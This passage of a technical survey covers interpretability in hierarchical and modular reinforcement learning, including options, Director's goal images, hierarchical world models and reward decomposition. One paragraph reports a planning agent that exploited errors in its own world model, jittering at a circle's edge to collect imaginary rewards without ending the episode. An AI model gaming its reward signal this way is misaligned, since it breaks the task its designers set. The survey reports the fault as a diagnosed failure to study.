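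Matthews and colleagues then tested whether the manager's advantage came from looking further ahead. Changing its discount factor had little effect, and a manager with a value close to 0.99 still beat an ordinary agent with 0.9995, which gives distant rewards far more weight. They conclude that the benefit comes from exploration, though the experiment mainly rules out looking further ahead as the cause. The five weights have plain names, but a mixture of them is harder to interpret than "go to the key". The designers also did not require any one of the rewards to produce sensible behaviour alone.

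Hierarchy can also help agents that never explore. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the hierarchical agent HIQL succeeded 91% of the time, while a comparable agent without a hierarchy succeeded 16% of the time. Zhou and Kao give two reasons. When a goal is far away, the estimated values of the possible next moves are almost the same, so errors in the estimates hide the differences. Recordings are also more likely to contain good moves towards a nearby goal than towards a distant one.

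They used both observations to train a single policy. A helper policy first learns to reach nearby subgoals taken from the recordings, and the main policy then learns to imitate it wherever a subgoal brings the robot closer to its final goal. The main policy succeeded 90% of the time in the same maze, and on all 20 datasets it either matched or beat HIQL or came within three percentage points of it. In a giant maze with a humanoid robot, it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL. As before, subgoals were valuable during training, but the finished agent didn't need to produce them.

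### When options lose their meaning

h-DQN's goals keep their meaning because people defined them. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a method that learns each option's policy and its termination function together from the task reward, with no list of goals. As Klissarov and colleagues describe, this often goes wrong in one of two ways. The options may shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may take over and run through every episode. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) also reports options that become nearly identical.

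Options shrink because of the quantity that trains the termination function:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)

A compares the value of the current option with that of the best one available, so it can never be positive. If the current option has a value of 5.0 and the best has 5.1, A is −0.1 and training makes the current option more likely to stop. Liu and Jing point out in *When Do Options Help?* (2026) that training never makes an option less likely to stop in any state. A common remedy is to add a switching cost to A. With a cost of 0.2, the sum becomes +0.1 and the option tends to continue. Too high a cost could keep one option running indefinitely.

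*The Termination Critic* (2019) offers another remedy, training options to end where the outcome is predictable. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) still describes options that learn to stop at nearly every step, and proposes an adaptive switching cost.

Options can become degenerate without lowering the score, but an observer then loses most of what they could have learned from them. If every option lasts one step, the list of chosen options is as long as the list of moves and no easier to follow. If one option dominates, the label never changes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows this with two robot paths coloured by active option, a healthy one with three colours and a degenerate one with a single colour.

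Options that seem to work well may still change their behaviour later. In *Attention Option-Critic* (2022), the original method's options kept changing considerably even after performance had levelled off. A description of such an option soon goes out of date, and the agent struggles to learn a model of where the option will end.

Liu and Jing tested whether extra options work as skills. Their agents had to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, the task first used to show that option-critic learns faster with more options. When they forced every option to stop after one step, the improvement remained. In a version of the task with a penalty for every move, going from one option to eight cut the average number of steps to the goal from 963 to 117 with learned termination, and to 123 with forced stops.

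They traced the improvement to a fault inside the options. The policies committed to the first action that looked good and then stopped learning, so a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states. This rate was the same with one option as with eight. But the options failed in different places, and the share of states where all of them were wrong fell from 59% to 4%. To repair the fault, Liu and Jing took half-trained agents and made 10% of their moves random for the rest of training. They then measured the average number of steps to the goal with these random moves switched off:

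| Number of options | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

After the repair, one option did as well as eight had done without it, and adding more options no longer helped. The experiment covers one method on small navigation tasks, but it is a reason to be cautious when interpreting learned options. An observer might have named the eight options after rooms or routes, when they were mostly imperfect copies of a single policy, each compensating for errors in the others. In h-DQN, a fixed rule ends each goal, so the worker cannot shorten its goals to single steps, but the manager could still come to choose one goal almost all the time.

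## Director: hierarchy, a world model and an exploration bonus in one agent

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents Director, an agent that combines a manager and a worker with a world model and an intrinsic reward for exploration. Director learns its goals from screen images, while h-DQN needed a hand-made list of goals. The world model can turn a goal into a picture, so learned goals can be readable.

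### From image to goal

The world model consists of four networks that train together on recorded experience. One compresses the images and actions so far into a state of 1,024 numbers. The others predict the next state, redraw the image and predict the reward. The state combines information from several moments, so it can include facts that no single image shows, such as speed.

Director trains a goal autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a state and then reconstruct it. Without it, the manager would have to choose 1,024 numbers at a time, which would give it a very large space of possible goals. The encoder turns the state into an 8-by-8 grid with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, which allows 8⁸ codes, or about 16.8 million. Since many codes share some rows, the manager can apply what it learns about one code to others.

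While the agent acts, the signals pass through the modules in this order:

1. The world model updates the state from the latest image.
2. Every eight steps, the manager reads the state and picks a code.
3. The goal decoder turns the code into a goal g, which has 1,024 numbers like any other state.
4. At each step, the worker reads the current state and g, and chooses a move.

A goal can be much more than eight steps away, and the manager often learned to choose the most distant goals the worker could reach.

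### Separate rewards and separate training

The worker earns reward for making the state resemble the goal. With s′ for the new state, Hafner and colleagues define the reward as follows:

r = (g/m) · (s′/m), where m is the larger of the lengths of g and s′

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose states had only two numbers and the goal were (3, 4). The state (3, 4) would earn 1. The states (1.5, 2) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, but one is half as long as the goal and the other twice as long, so each would earn 0.5. Ordinary cosine similarity compares only directions, so it would give all three states 1. The worker could then stay near the origin, where a small movement is enough to point towards any goal. To earn the full "max-cosine" reward, the worker must match the goal's length as well.

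The manager earns the task reward and an exploration bonus, which is the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error:

bonus = ‖ decoder(encoder(s′)) − s′ ‖²

The autoencoder trains on states from the replay memory, so it reconstructs familiar states well and new ones badly. The manager's exploration bonus is this reconstruction error. Without the bonus, the agent might keep returning to the states where the worker has practised most. The manager has one critic for the task reward and one for the exploration reward. It divides each return by a running measure of that return's spread, then adds the two with weights of 1.0 for the task and 0.1 for exploration.

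Both policies learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps. To train the manager, Director keeps every eighth state and adds up the rewards in between. To train the worker, it cuts the sequence wherever the goal changes. The worker's critic then estimates how much more reward would follow if the goal stayed the same, which lets the worker learn to reach distant goals.

When one network feeds another, training the second can also change the first, because the gradient used to adjust the weights passes back through the connection. Director blocks several of these paths. The autoencoder learns from the world model's states, but its errors do not change the world model. Each policy's update holds the returns and its critic's estimates fixed, so it does not change the critic. The modules still affect one another through the experience they generate, but each has its own training signal.

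The worker receives the decoded goal instead of the 8-by-8 code. The autoencoder keeps learning, so the same code may stand for different states at different points in training. Using the decoded goal largely separates the worker's learning from these changes. It also helps with inspection, because the decoded goal is a world-model state and the world model already has a network that turns states into images.

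### Ant mazes and pin pads

Hafner and colleagues compared Director with two agents that have no hierarchy. One is the second version of Dreamer, whose world model and learning method they built Director on. The other, Plan2Explore, adds a reward for disagreement among predictors, with the same weights of 1.0 and 0.1.

In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot has to find an object using a first-person camera and sensors in its body. The agent controls the joints 50 times a second and earns reward only while it touches the object. Earlier experiments made such mazes easier, for example by giving HIRO the coordinates of the robot and the goal. Director had only coloured walls to navigate by.

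The pin pad tasks remove the difficulty of walking. The agent moves a black square over coloured pads and earns 10 points for stepping on all of them in the right order. A display shows which pads have already been activated, so the agent doesn't need a long memory.

| Task | Dreamer | Plan2Explore | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ant maze | Succeeds | Some early progress | Succeeds |
| Three larger ant mazes | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
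| Three pads | Sometimes succeeds | Much better than Dreamer | Succeeds |
| Four pads | Fails | Some reward | Succeeds |
| Five pads | Fails | Struggles | Succeeds |
| Six pads | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

In the mazes, Plan2Explore's movements were so chaotic that the robot often flipped over. An ablation of Director's exploration bonus supports this explanation. The manager needed the bonus to learn the ant maze, but adding one for the worker made the leg movements chaotic and lowered performance. Exploration seems to work here when it applies to the choice of goals, and the worker that controls the joints is trained only to reach them.

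The ablation also shows that the hierarchy was not enough by itself, which fits the results of Nachum and colleagues. However, Hafner and colleagues did not train a single-level "shadow" agent on Director's experience, so it is unclear whether the finished agent needs its goals.

### Standard tasks and ablations

Hafner and colleagues tested two versions of Director on tasks that need less planning, including 55 Atari games, 20 simulated-robot tasks and the survival game *Crafter*. They used the same settings throughout. In the standard version, the worker earned reward only for reaching goals. This version learned many of the tasks but performed worse than Dreamer overall. In the other version, the worker also received the task reward, with half the weight of the goal reward. This version matched Dreamer overall and had a higher median Atari score.

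The higher-scoring version is harder to interpret because its worker also earns task reward, which may lead it away from its goal. A picture of the goal then shows only part of what the worker is optimized for.

Another ablation removed the autoencoder, so the manager had to choose all 1,024 numbers. This worked surprisingly well on some tasks but failed where rewards were rarer. Hafner and colleagues also tried three other goal rewards. Two that used the same kind of multiplication did well, while plain distance between state and goal did much worse. The researchers suspect that, with multiplication, a goal can leave part of the state unspecified by having zeros in the matching positions, whereas a distance measure would require those parts of the state to be zero too.

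The additions to Dreamer took about 250 lines of code and made training about 20% slower. Each run finished within a day on one graphics processor.

### What the goal images show

Hafner and colleagues call Director's decisions interpretable because the world model can decode its goals into images. Director chooses these goals itself. In one of the ant mazes, the images show a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, and finally the brown wall behind it. Heading for that last wall takes the robot onto the object. In *Crafter*, the images show more wood in the inventory at the bottom of the screen, followed by a pickaxe and a sword. Later goals show a cave where the player can find stone and, as night falls, a cave or small island where the player can hide from monsters.

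Some goal images are less informative. In *Pong*, the goal is a screen with a higher score, which doesn't show an observer how the worker will win the point. h-DQN's "key" goal has the same limitation.

A goal image can also show things that don't matter. In a first-person task about collecting objects, the worker reached the balloons in its goals regardless of the wall textures in the images. If the explanation about zeros is right, some parts of a goal have little effect on the worker's reward, but the decoder draws a complete scene without marking which parts those are.

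Other information in a goal doesn't appear in the picture. For a simulated two-legged walker, the pictures show a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. But a goal is a world-model state, which can include velocity, and Hafner and colleagues think the manager's goals probably also specify high forward speed. Two goals could therefore produce the same picture while requiring quite different movements.

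In the standard version, the goal meets one test of transparency because it certainly helps drive the behaviour. The worker chooses its moves from the state and the goal, and earns reward only for matching the goal. It is less certain that a person who sees the image of the goal can predict what the worker will do. The paper shows example episodes but reports no test with users, and its checklist marks the questions about human participants as not applicable. It also reports no intervention in which the researchers replaced the manager's goal and watched where the worker went. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the images "may permit auditing of failures after-the-fact" and may let an observer intervene, but they tested neither use.

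Both tests would be easy to set up. Researchers could encode a view of another corridor, give it to the worker as its goal, and ask people to predict the robot's route from the decoded picture. To see how much the picture leaves out, they could change the goal vector in ways that barely alter the picture and check whether the behaviour changes.

### Later hierarchical world models

Director's manager sets a goal every eight steps, but its world model predicts one step at a time. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the upper level its own model, which usually predicted eight steps at once. On two navigation tasks and two simulated-robot tasks, their agent at best matched a single-level agent, and it did clearly worse at making a two-legged "cheetah" run.

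Schiewer and colleagues traced part of the problem to the upper-level agent exploiting errors in its model. In one task, the agent earned a reward for entering a circle, which should have ended the episode, but it sometimes jittered at the edge instead of going straight in. They plotted the positions that the upper model predicted and marked where it predicted a reward and where it predicted the end of the episode. With actions from recorded experience, the two areas overlapped. With the upper agent's own actions, the model predicted rewards in some places where it did not predict the end of the episode, so the agent could collect imaginary rewards there repeatedly.

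Readable predictions helped find a fault here, and changing the source of the actions helped locate it. However, the task was easy to read because each observation contained the agent's position, and the people reading the plots had built the system. Schiewer and colleagues could also decode goals into observations, as in Director. Director's goal reward worked less well for them. On the cheetah task, it reached higher scores than a distance measure, but training was unstable and performance sometimes collapsed.

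Another possible weakness is that Director's manager can choose a goal that the worker cannot reach. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) address this in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*. Their agent, MRS, replaces Director's goal autoencoder with modules that propose states about 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps from the present one, and keeps one module without a time limit. The manager chooses among their proposals. These are average scores from four runs:

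| Task | Director | DreamerV3 | MRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 435 | 922 | 866 |
| Four-legged robot running | 719 | 937 | 925 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | −52 | −87 | −36 |
| Medium ant maze | 2,035 | 0 | 2,299 |
| Large ant maze | 1,982 | 0 | 2,224 |

Director did well on tasks with rare rewards but badly on tasks that needed quick, precise movement. MRS removed most of that disadvantage, although DreamerV3 trained four times as often as Director and MRS. MRS still proposes world-model states, and the paper includes sample images of them. It also shows how far ahead the manager aims, which Director's images do not.

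Sharma and colleagues overrode this choice in trained agents. Forcing the cheetah to use only the 16-step module lowered its average score from 861 to 483, and making the choice at random lowered it to 729. The manager's choice of time span affects performance, but the experiment did not test whether people could predict behaviour from the proposed goals.

*DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025), by the same researchers, describes an agent that plans with a tree of goals. Given the current state and a distant goal, the manager proposes a state between them. The agent divides each half again until the worker can cover every part, which it checks by simulating the worker in the world model. During training, the value of a plan depends on its weaker half, so an easy step cannot compensate for an impossible one.

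In a maze of 25 rooms, DHP reached the goal in 99% of trials and took 71 steps on average, compared with 82% and 158 steps for the best earlier method. An observer can see a series of images leading from the distant goal back to the next target, which is more informative than Director's single image. Sharma and colleagues call the agent "highly interpretable and predictable", but report no test in which people predicted its behaviour.

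They also tried a Director-style exploration bonus. The agent went to unfamiliar places and then tended to stay there, which produced poor experience for learning to plan. Rewarding unfamiliar transitions and stretches of path worked better. The bonus that was so important in the ant mazes may therefore be a poor choice for other hierarchies.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a planner that searches for actions inside a world model instead of using learned policies. HWM is given a picture of the desired result. Its upper level searches over long movements, and the first state it predicts becomes a subgoal for a lower-level search over short movements. On a real robot arm, HWM picked up and placed a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%. A planner with the same lower-level model but no hierarchy never succeeded.

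HWM's subgoals are readable in much the same way as Director's. A separate decoder, which plays no part in training or planning, turns them into images for people to look at. Even blurry images often showed the direction of movement or the moment of contact, and sharper ones would not necessarily have meant better subgoals. Describing each long movement with only four numbers made the predictions less precise, but it worked best because the lower level could reach the resulting subgoals more easily.

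*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* also reports an experiment close to the intervention that Director lacked. The researchers gave the lower level pictures of the arm at the point where it should grasp the object, to use as subgoals. Both the hierarchical and the single-level planner then succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The lower level can therefore follow a goal that a person has chosen and can see. The result also helped to locate the original fault, since it showed that the model was accurate enough even while control was poor. However, people made these pictures, so the experiment does not show how well people can read the subgoals that HWM generates.

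*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) replaced HWM's upper-level search with a small trained network and left the rest unchanged. Success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated tasks and stayed level on the fourth. The upper model still produces a predicted state as the subgoal, so a decoder could still display it.

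HWM describes states the same way at both levels, whereas the planner in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own description. Each level learns to predict its own future states without reconstructing images, and its steps cover twice as much time as those of the level below. In an ant maze, three levels raised success from 18% to 73% with less computation for planning. A version whose levels shared one description reached a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate.

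Zhang and colleagues used probes to measure what information each level retained. The robot's position was easy to recover at every level, but its body pose became harder to recover at higher levels. In images from decoders they trained afterwards, the legs also became less distinct at higher levels. These results are better evidence of what a goal contains than Director's images are, because the probes measured the missing information separately from the pictures. The probes don't show which of the remaining information the planner uses.

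The levels did not always divide information so clearly. In two simulated manipulation tasks, where fast and slow movements differed less in speed, the higher levels discarded little. On videos of real robots in many different rooms, the basic method failed completely because the background was so easy to predict that the encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the robot. Zhang and colleagues had to add a training task, in which the model recovered the action from two consecutive states, so that the encoder would keep information about the robot.

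## Hybrid Reward Architecture: separate learners for separate rewards

h-DQN and Director divide decisions between two levels, and the worker pursues one goal at a time. Reward decomposition instead splits the reward into named parts, so that R = Σ R_c, and trains a separate learner on each part. In a maze game, one part might be the points for food and another the penalty for meeting a ghost. All the learners run at once, and each supplies a Q-value for every action.

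Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents from separate learners, each with its own reward. An arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. They found that training the learners with one standard algorithm leads to the best overall policy, but training them with another does not.

### When the sum is correct

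The return is a sum of rewards, so under any fixed policy the expected return for the whole reward is the sum of the expected returns for its parts. The Q-values therefore add up correctly as long as every learner evaluates the same policy. Two common targets for learner c differ on this point:

- Sarsa: r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the whole agent takes next
- Q-learning: r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′), where each learner takes its own maximum

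With Sarsa, every learner uses the same next action a′, so their targets add up to r + γ Q(s′, a′), the target a single learner would use for the total reward. With Q-learning, each learner takes the maximum over its own action values. One learner's maximum may come from going left and another's from going right, in which case the sum includes value from both actions even though the agent can take only one.

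Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. An agent can reach either of two goals in one move, which ends the episode, or it can stay where it is. If each goal pays 1 and γ is 0.9, Q-learning produces these values:

| Action | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

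The agent stays put forever. Each learner's value of 0.9 would be right if that learner chose the next move, but they cannot both choose it. If the learners evaluated the agent's actual behavior, and it was going to head for goal 1 next, staying would be worth 0.9 to the first learner and nothing to the second, so going at once would be better.

Laroche and colleagues found the same fault in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the Q-learning agent went to the middle of the maze and waited until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 gave nearly optimal play but made distant fruit almost worthless, so a little random noise in the rewards was enough to hide its value. Learners that evaluated the agent's own policy played nearly as well with γ at 0.9 and were much less affected by noise.

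The proof that such learners reach the best policy requires each of them to observe the full state. But designers often split the reward so that each learner can have a small input. A learner that observes only one fruit can't predict how the other fruits will affect the agent's movement. For this reason, Laroche and colleagues had no such guarantee in Pac-Boy, although training still converged in all their experiments.

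Sarsa's values also include the effects of random exploratory moves made during training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), which studied whether split values help people understand an agent, traced exaggerated penalties for harming allies to these moves.

### Heads, fruit and ghosts

The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) gives up the guarantee of an optimal policy in return for values that are easier to learn. As van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, each part of the reward has its own head, a set of outputs with one Q-value per action. The heads may share the lower layers of a network, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum across heads. Each head k trains towards one of two targets:

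- Its own best policy: R_k + γ max Q_k(s′, a′)
- A random policy: R_k + γ × the average of Q_k(s′, a′) over all actions

The first target has the fault that kept Pac-Boy in the middle of the maze. The second avoids it because all the heads evaluate the same random policy, so their sum is exactly that policy's Q-value for the whole reward. The agent still picks the action with the highest sum, so it doesn't move at random itself. Random-policy values can guide this choice because even an agent moving at random is more likely to reach a fruit soon if it starts nearby.

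The first test used a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held fruit in each episode. The agent earned 1 for each fruit and had 300 steps to find them all. van Seijen and colleagues gave HRA and DQN identical networks, with 110 inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units and ten groups of four outputs that the last layer added together. DQN trained on the error in the total, while HRA trained each group on the error for its own fruit. HRA did clearly better, and because the networks were the same, the improvement must come from the training targets.

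Later experiments added more knowledge about the task. Showing each head only the agent's position and that head's fruit improved HRA but made DQN worse. Giving HRA a list of the states where a head could get no further reward led to another large improvement, partly because the problem became small enough for an exact table. In the last version, the agent learned how to reach all ten locations whether or not they held fruit, and each head used the values for its location only when a fruit was there.

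*Ms. Pac-Man* needed much more preparation. The researchers extracted the positions of the pellets, ghosts and fruit from the screen, gave each object its own reward and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. For each map position it discovered, HRA learned a value between 0 and 1 for each move as a way of getting there. It then multiplied these values by a weight for the object at that position. If moving left has a value of 0.8 for a position, a 10-point pellet there adds 8 to the total for "left", while a ghost there subtracts 800. The agent learned about 1,800 such value functions, each with around a thousand states, while the full game has about 10⁷⁷ states.

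| Player | Fixed start | Starts from human play |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agents | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| A3C, from pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

A3C, an actor-critic method, trained on 800 million frames, compared with about 150 million for HRA. Object positions hardly helped A3C, so they alone can't explain HRA's score. But HRA also had the ghost penalty, the separate location learners and hand-set multipliers, and the experiment did not test what each contributed. The fruit task is better evidence for reward decomposition itself. A further version of HRA reached the maximum score of 999,990 by repeating the moves it had recorded on levels it completed without losing a life. This works only because the game always starts the same way.

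### Reading and repairing the heads

HRA's heads are closer to real modules than Rainbow's duelling streams are, because each head has its own reward and its own learning signal. An observer can list how much each pellet and ghost contributed to a move, and these contributions add up to the total that decided the move.

The split helped the researchers repair a fault during development. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse with more training. The researchers examined its games and found that it struggled to finish levels because the ghosts' negative values outweighed the pellets' values when only a few pellets remained. They rescaled the combined values of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost multiplier, which a single-network agent would not have had, from −1,000 to −10. The scores then kept rising. This repair changed how the agent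 combined its values, but not what the location learners were trained to predict.

However, these values are easy to misread. A large negative value for a ghost describes what would happen if Ms. Pac-Man made one move and then wandered at random, since a random walker near a ghost often runs into it. It doesn't predict that the ghost will actually catch her. Laroche and colleagues note that an agent using such values would avoid crossing a bridge, because a random walker could fall off. With the first target, a head's value is the reward it would collect if it controlled every later move. Only learners that evaluate the agent's own policy, as in Q-decomposition with Sarsa, predict the reward the agent will collect.

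Each part of the reward also needs a plain meaning for people to understand it. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that separates positive from negative rewards only because it takes logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers. According to *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), HRA has a successor for continuous actions, HDPG, which adjusts the weights of the reward components as it learns.

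### Adding values or choosing a module

Instead of adding values, an arbitrator can choose one module and take that module's preferred action. This is easy to follow, since at each step an observer can name the module in control, but it can miss a good compromise. Suppose two modules value three actions as follows:

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 8 | 8 | 16 |
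| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The middle action has the highest summed value and is nearly ideal for both modules. Arbitration can only select one module's top action, which is left for module 1 and right for module 2, so it never selects the middle.

Summing has its own weakness when different people write the modules, because they may use different reward scales. If whoever wrote module 2 used rewards ten times as large, its values would be 0, 80 and 100. The sums would become 10, 88 and 100, and the agent would go right. Module 2's preferences would be the same, but module 1 would have lost almost all its influence. Arbitration by preferred action is unaffected as long as the arbitrator does not use the modules' values to choose between modules.

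Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to let programmers reuse modules without adjusting their rewards. They cite a proof, related to Arrow's theorem about voting, that with three or more actions no method of combining preferences can have five reasonable properties at once. Two of these are that rescaling a module's values does not change the result and that no module always decides. Their algorithm, Arbi-Q, gives up the second by treating the arbitrator as a special module that always decides. The arbitrator is a reinforcement learner with a separate reward for the agent's overall success. Its actions are "listen to module 1", "listen to module 2" and so on.

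Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a 5 × 5 grid where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. The food module earns 1 for eating and loses 0.1 on any step without eating. The wolf module loses 1 for meeting the wolf and earns 0.1 otherwise. With these rewards, Arbi-Q scored about the same as an agent that added the modules' values. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the summing agent's score fell, while Arbi-Q's did not. Arbi-Q had some extra help, though, because its arbitrator's reward was the test score, a signal the summing agent never received.

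Arbi-Q misses compromises, and it needs someone to write the arbitrator's reward. The arbitrator may also need the full state, which combines the positions of the rabbit, food and wolf. There are 15,625 such states, whereas each module needs only 625. An arbitrator that uses the full state must learn 31,250 values to choose between two modules, half as many as an undivided learner with four moves would need.

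*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches. Its arbitrator, GRACIAS, uses the overall reward to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state, then adds the weighted Q-values. In the three-action example, weights of 1 and 0.1 would undo the tenfold rescaling and make the middle action best again. Weights can also help an agent that is stuck between two goals. If the second learner's weight is 0, going to goal 1 is worth 1 and staying is worth only 0.9.

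Gupta and colleagues report that GRACIAS did better than summing or Arbi-Q on standard modular tasks. On the Atari game *Qbert*, it played about as well as DQN with double Q-learning and learned from less experience. An observer has to follow the weights as well as the values, and a neural network can change those weights at every step.

Modules can also be weighted by prediction, so that the one that best predicts the next state has the most influence. *Developmental Modular Reinforcement Learning*, by Xue and Alexandre, tests such an agent on a grid with four kinds of prey. Each of its four modules came to specialise in one direction of prey movement without being assigned it. The agent beat Arbi-Q, but it also beat a variant of Arbi-Q that used joint preferences, so the ability to compromise probably doesn't fully explain its advantage.

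### Rules, skills and memories in one agent

Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning (AMRL) extends this idea to modules that need not be reinforcement learners at all. Wolf and Musolesi (2025), in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give their agent four:

- Six written rules, such as "if there is lava in front of you, do not move forward"
- A skill that another agent learned earlier, such as unlocking a door
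- A memory of recorded play, which favours actions that earned high rewards in similar states
- A new policy that learns during the task

Every module outputs a probability for each action, so differences in reward scale no longer matter. A neural network, the selector, reads the state and gives the modules weights that add up to 1. With soft selection, the agent's policy is the weighted average:

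π(a | s) = Σ wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s)

With hard selection, the agent samples one module at each step, using the weights as probabilities, and follows only that module for that step. PPO trains the selector and the new policy together on the task reward.

Under soft selection, a rule is only one part of a weighted average. Suppose the skill has a weight of 0.5, the rules 0.3 and the new policy 0.2, with lava ahead. If the skill gives moving forward a probability of 0.9, the rules 0 and the new policy 0.5, the agent moves into the lava with probability 0.45 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.55. Wolf and Musolesi therefore describe an optional priority setting, in which a rule that applies blocks the forbidden action completely. This would prevent every unsafe action that the rules cover, whatever probabilities the other modules assign.

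They tested AMRL on Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In the lava tasks, it must find the gaps in one or two streams. KIAN and KoGuN are earlier methods that the researchers adapted to use the same supplied knowledge, and PPO has none. The scores are average rewards over ten runs:

| Task | AMRL, soft | AMRL, hard | KIAN | KoGuN | PPO |
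|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 6 × 6 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One lava stream | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Two lava streams | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Empty 16 × 16 room | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Soft selection was much better than hard selection on the larger DoorKey task and with two lava streams, where results varied widely between runs. It was also less affected by useless modules. With one lava stream, adding five modules that acted at random left soft selection at 0.90 but reduced hard selection from 0.86 to 0.01. Hard selection was therefore less reliable, although it is more readable because one module is responsible for each step.

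Much of AMRL's success depended on suitable knowledge. On the larger DoorKey task, AMRL earned an average reward of only 0.03 after 300,000 frames when it had no rules and its skill and memory came from an empty room. The average was 0.93 when it had rules and knowledge from a smaller DoorKey task.

Wolf and Musolesi argue that AMRL is easier to interpret because rules and skills are clearer than a newly trained network, and because there are fewer modules than actions to follow. Their main evidence is a plot of the selector's weights during one DoorKey episode, averaged over ten trained agents. The agents picked up the key at about the sixth action and unlocked the door at about the eleventh. After that, the selector shifted weight from the unlocking skill to the new policy, as expected once the door was open.

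The argument assumes that the modules are interpretable, which is true of the written rules but not of the skill or the new policy, which are neural networks. Once the door is open, the plot shows the agent relying more on the new policy, the module an observer knows least about. A weight also doesn't show how much a module changed the decision, because two modules may favour the same action. Wolf and Musolesi did not ask people to predict the agent's moves from the weights, or switch off the unlocking skill in a trained agent to see whether the agent needed it to open the door.

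## Reward bars: do split values help people understand an agent?

Researchers have tested split values on people, but they have rarely done so with the goals and world models of hierarchical agents. Participants usually see reward bars, a chart with one bar for each type of reward the agent expects from an action. Saulières counts ten works that explain an action by its expected reward, and eight of them split the reward by type.

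### From bars to a short explanation

An agent that learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward already has the numbers for a chart of reward bars. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compares two actions by subtracting one action's values from the other's, type by type. Without the subtraction, a tall bar can mislead. If an agent expects 50 points for finishing a race whichever way it steers, the bar for finishing is the tallest for every action, even though that reward has no effect on the choice.

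Suppose a racing agent prefers action A to action B for these reasons:

| Reward type | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|
| Progress | +30 |
| Fuel | +5 |
| Damage | −20 |
| Comfort | −3 |

A wins by 12 in total. With many reward types the full list becomes tiring to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the matter:

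- The disadvantage d is the total size of the losses, here 20 + 3 = 23.
- The positive reasons are the smallest set of gains whose sum exceeds d.
- The shortfall test v is the sum of those gains without the smallest of them.
- The negative reasons are the smallest set of losses whose total size exceeds v.

The gain of 30 on progress exceeds 23 by itself, so it is the only positive reason. Without it, v is 0, and any one loss exceeds that. The definition selects the largest loss, which is 20 for damage. The explanation is therefore that A does worse on damage but makes enough extra progress to outweigh it.

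If the gains were 15, 12 and 4, with the same losses, no single gain would outweigh the losses. The gains of 15 and 12 together do, with a sum of 27, so both become positive reasons, and v is 15. The loss of 20 is larger than 15, which shows why the agent's preference depends on both gains. If A is at least as good as B on every type, both sets are empty. If every gain is needed, the explanation of the gains is as long as the full list.

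### Accurate and inaccurate bars

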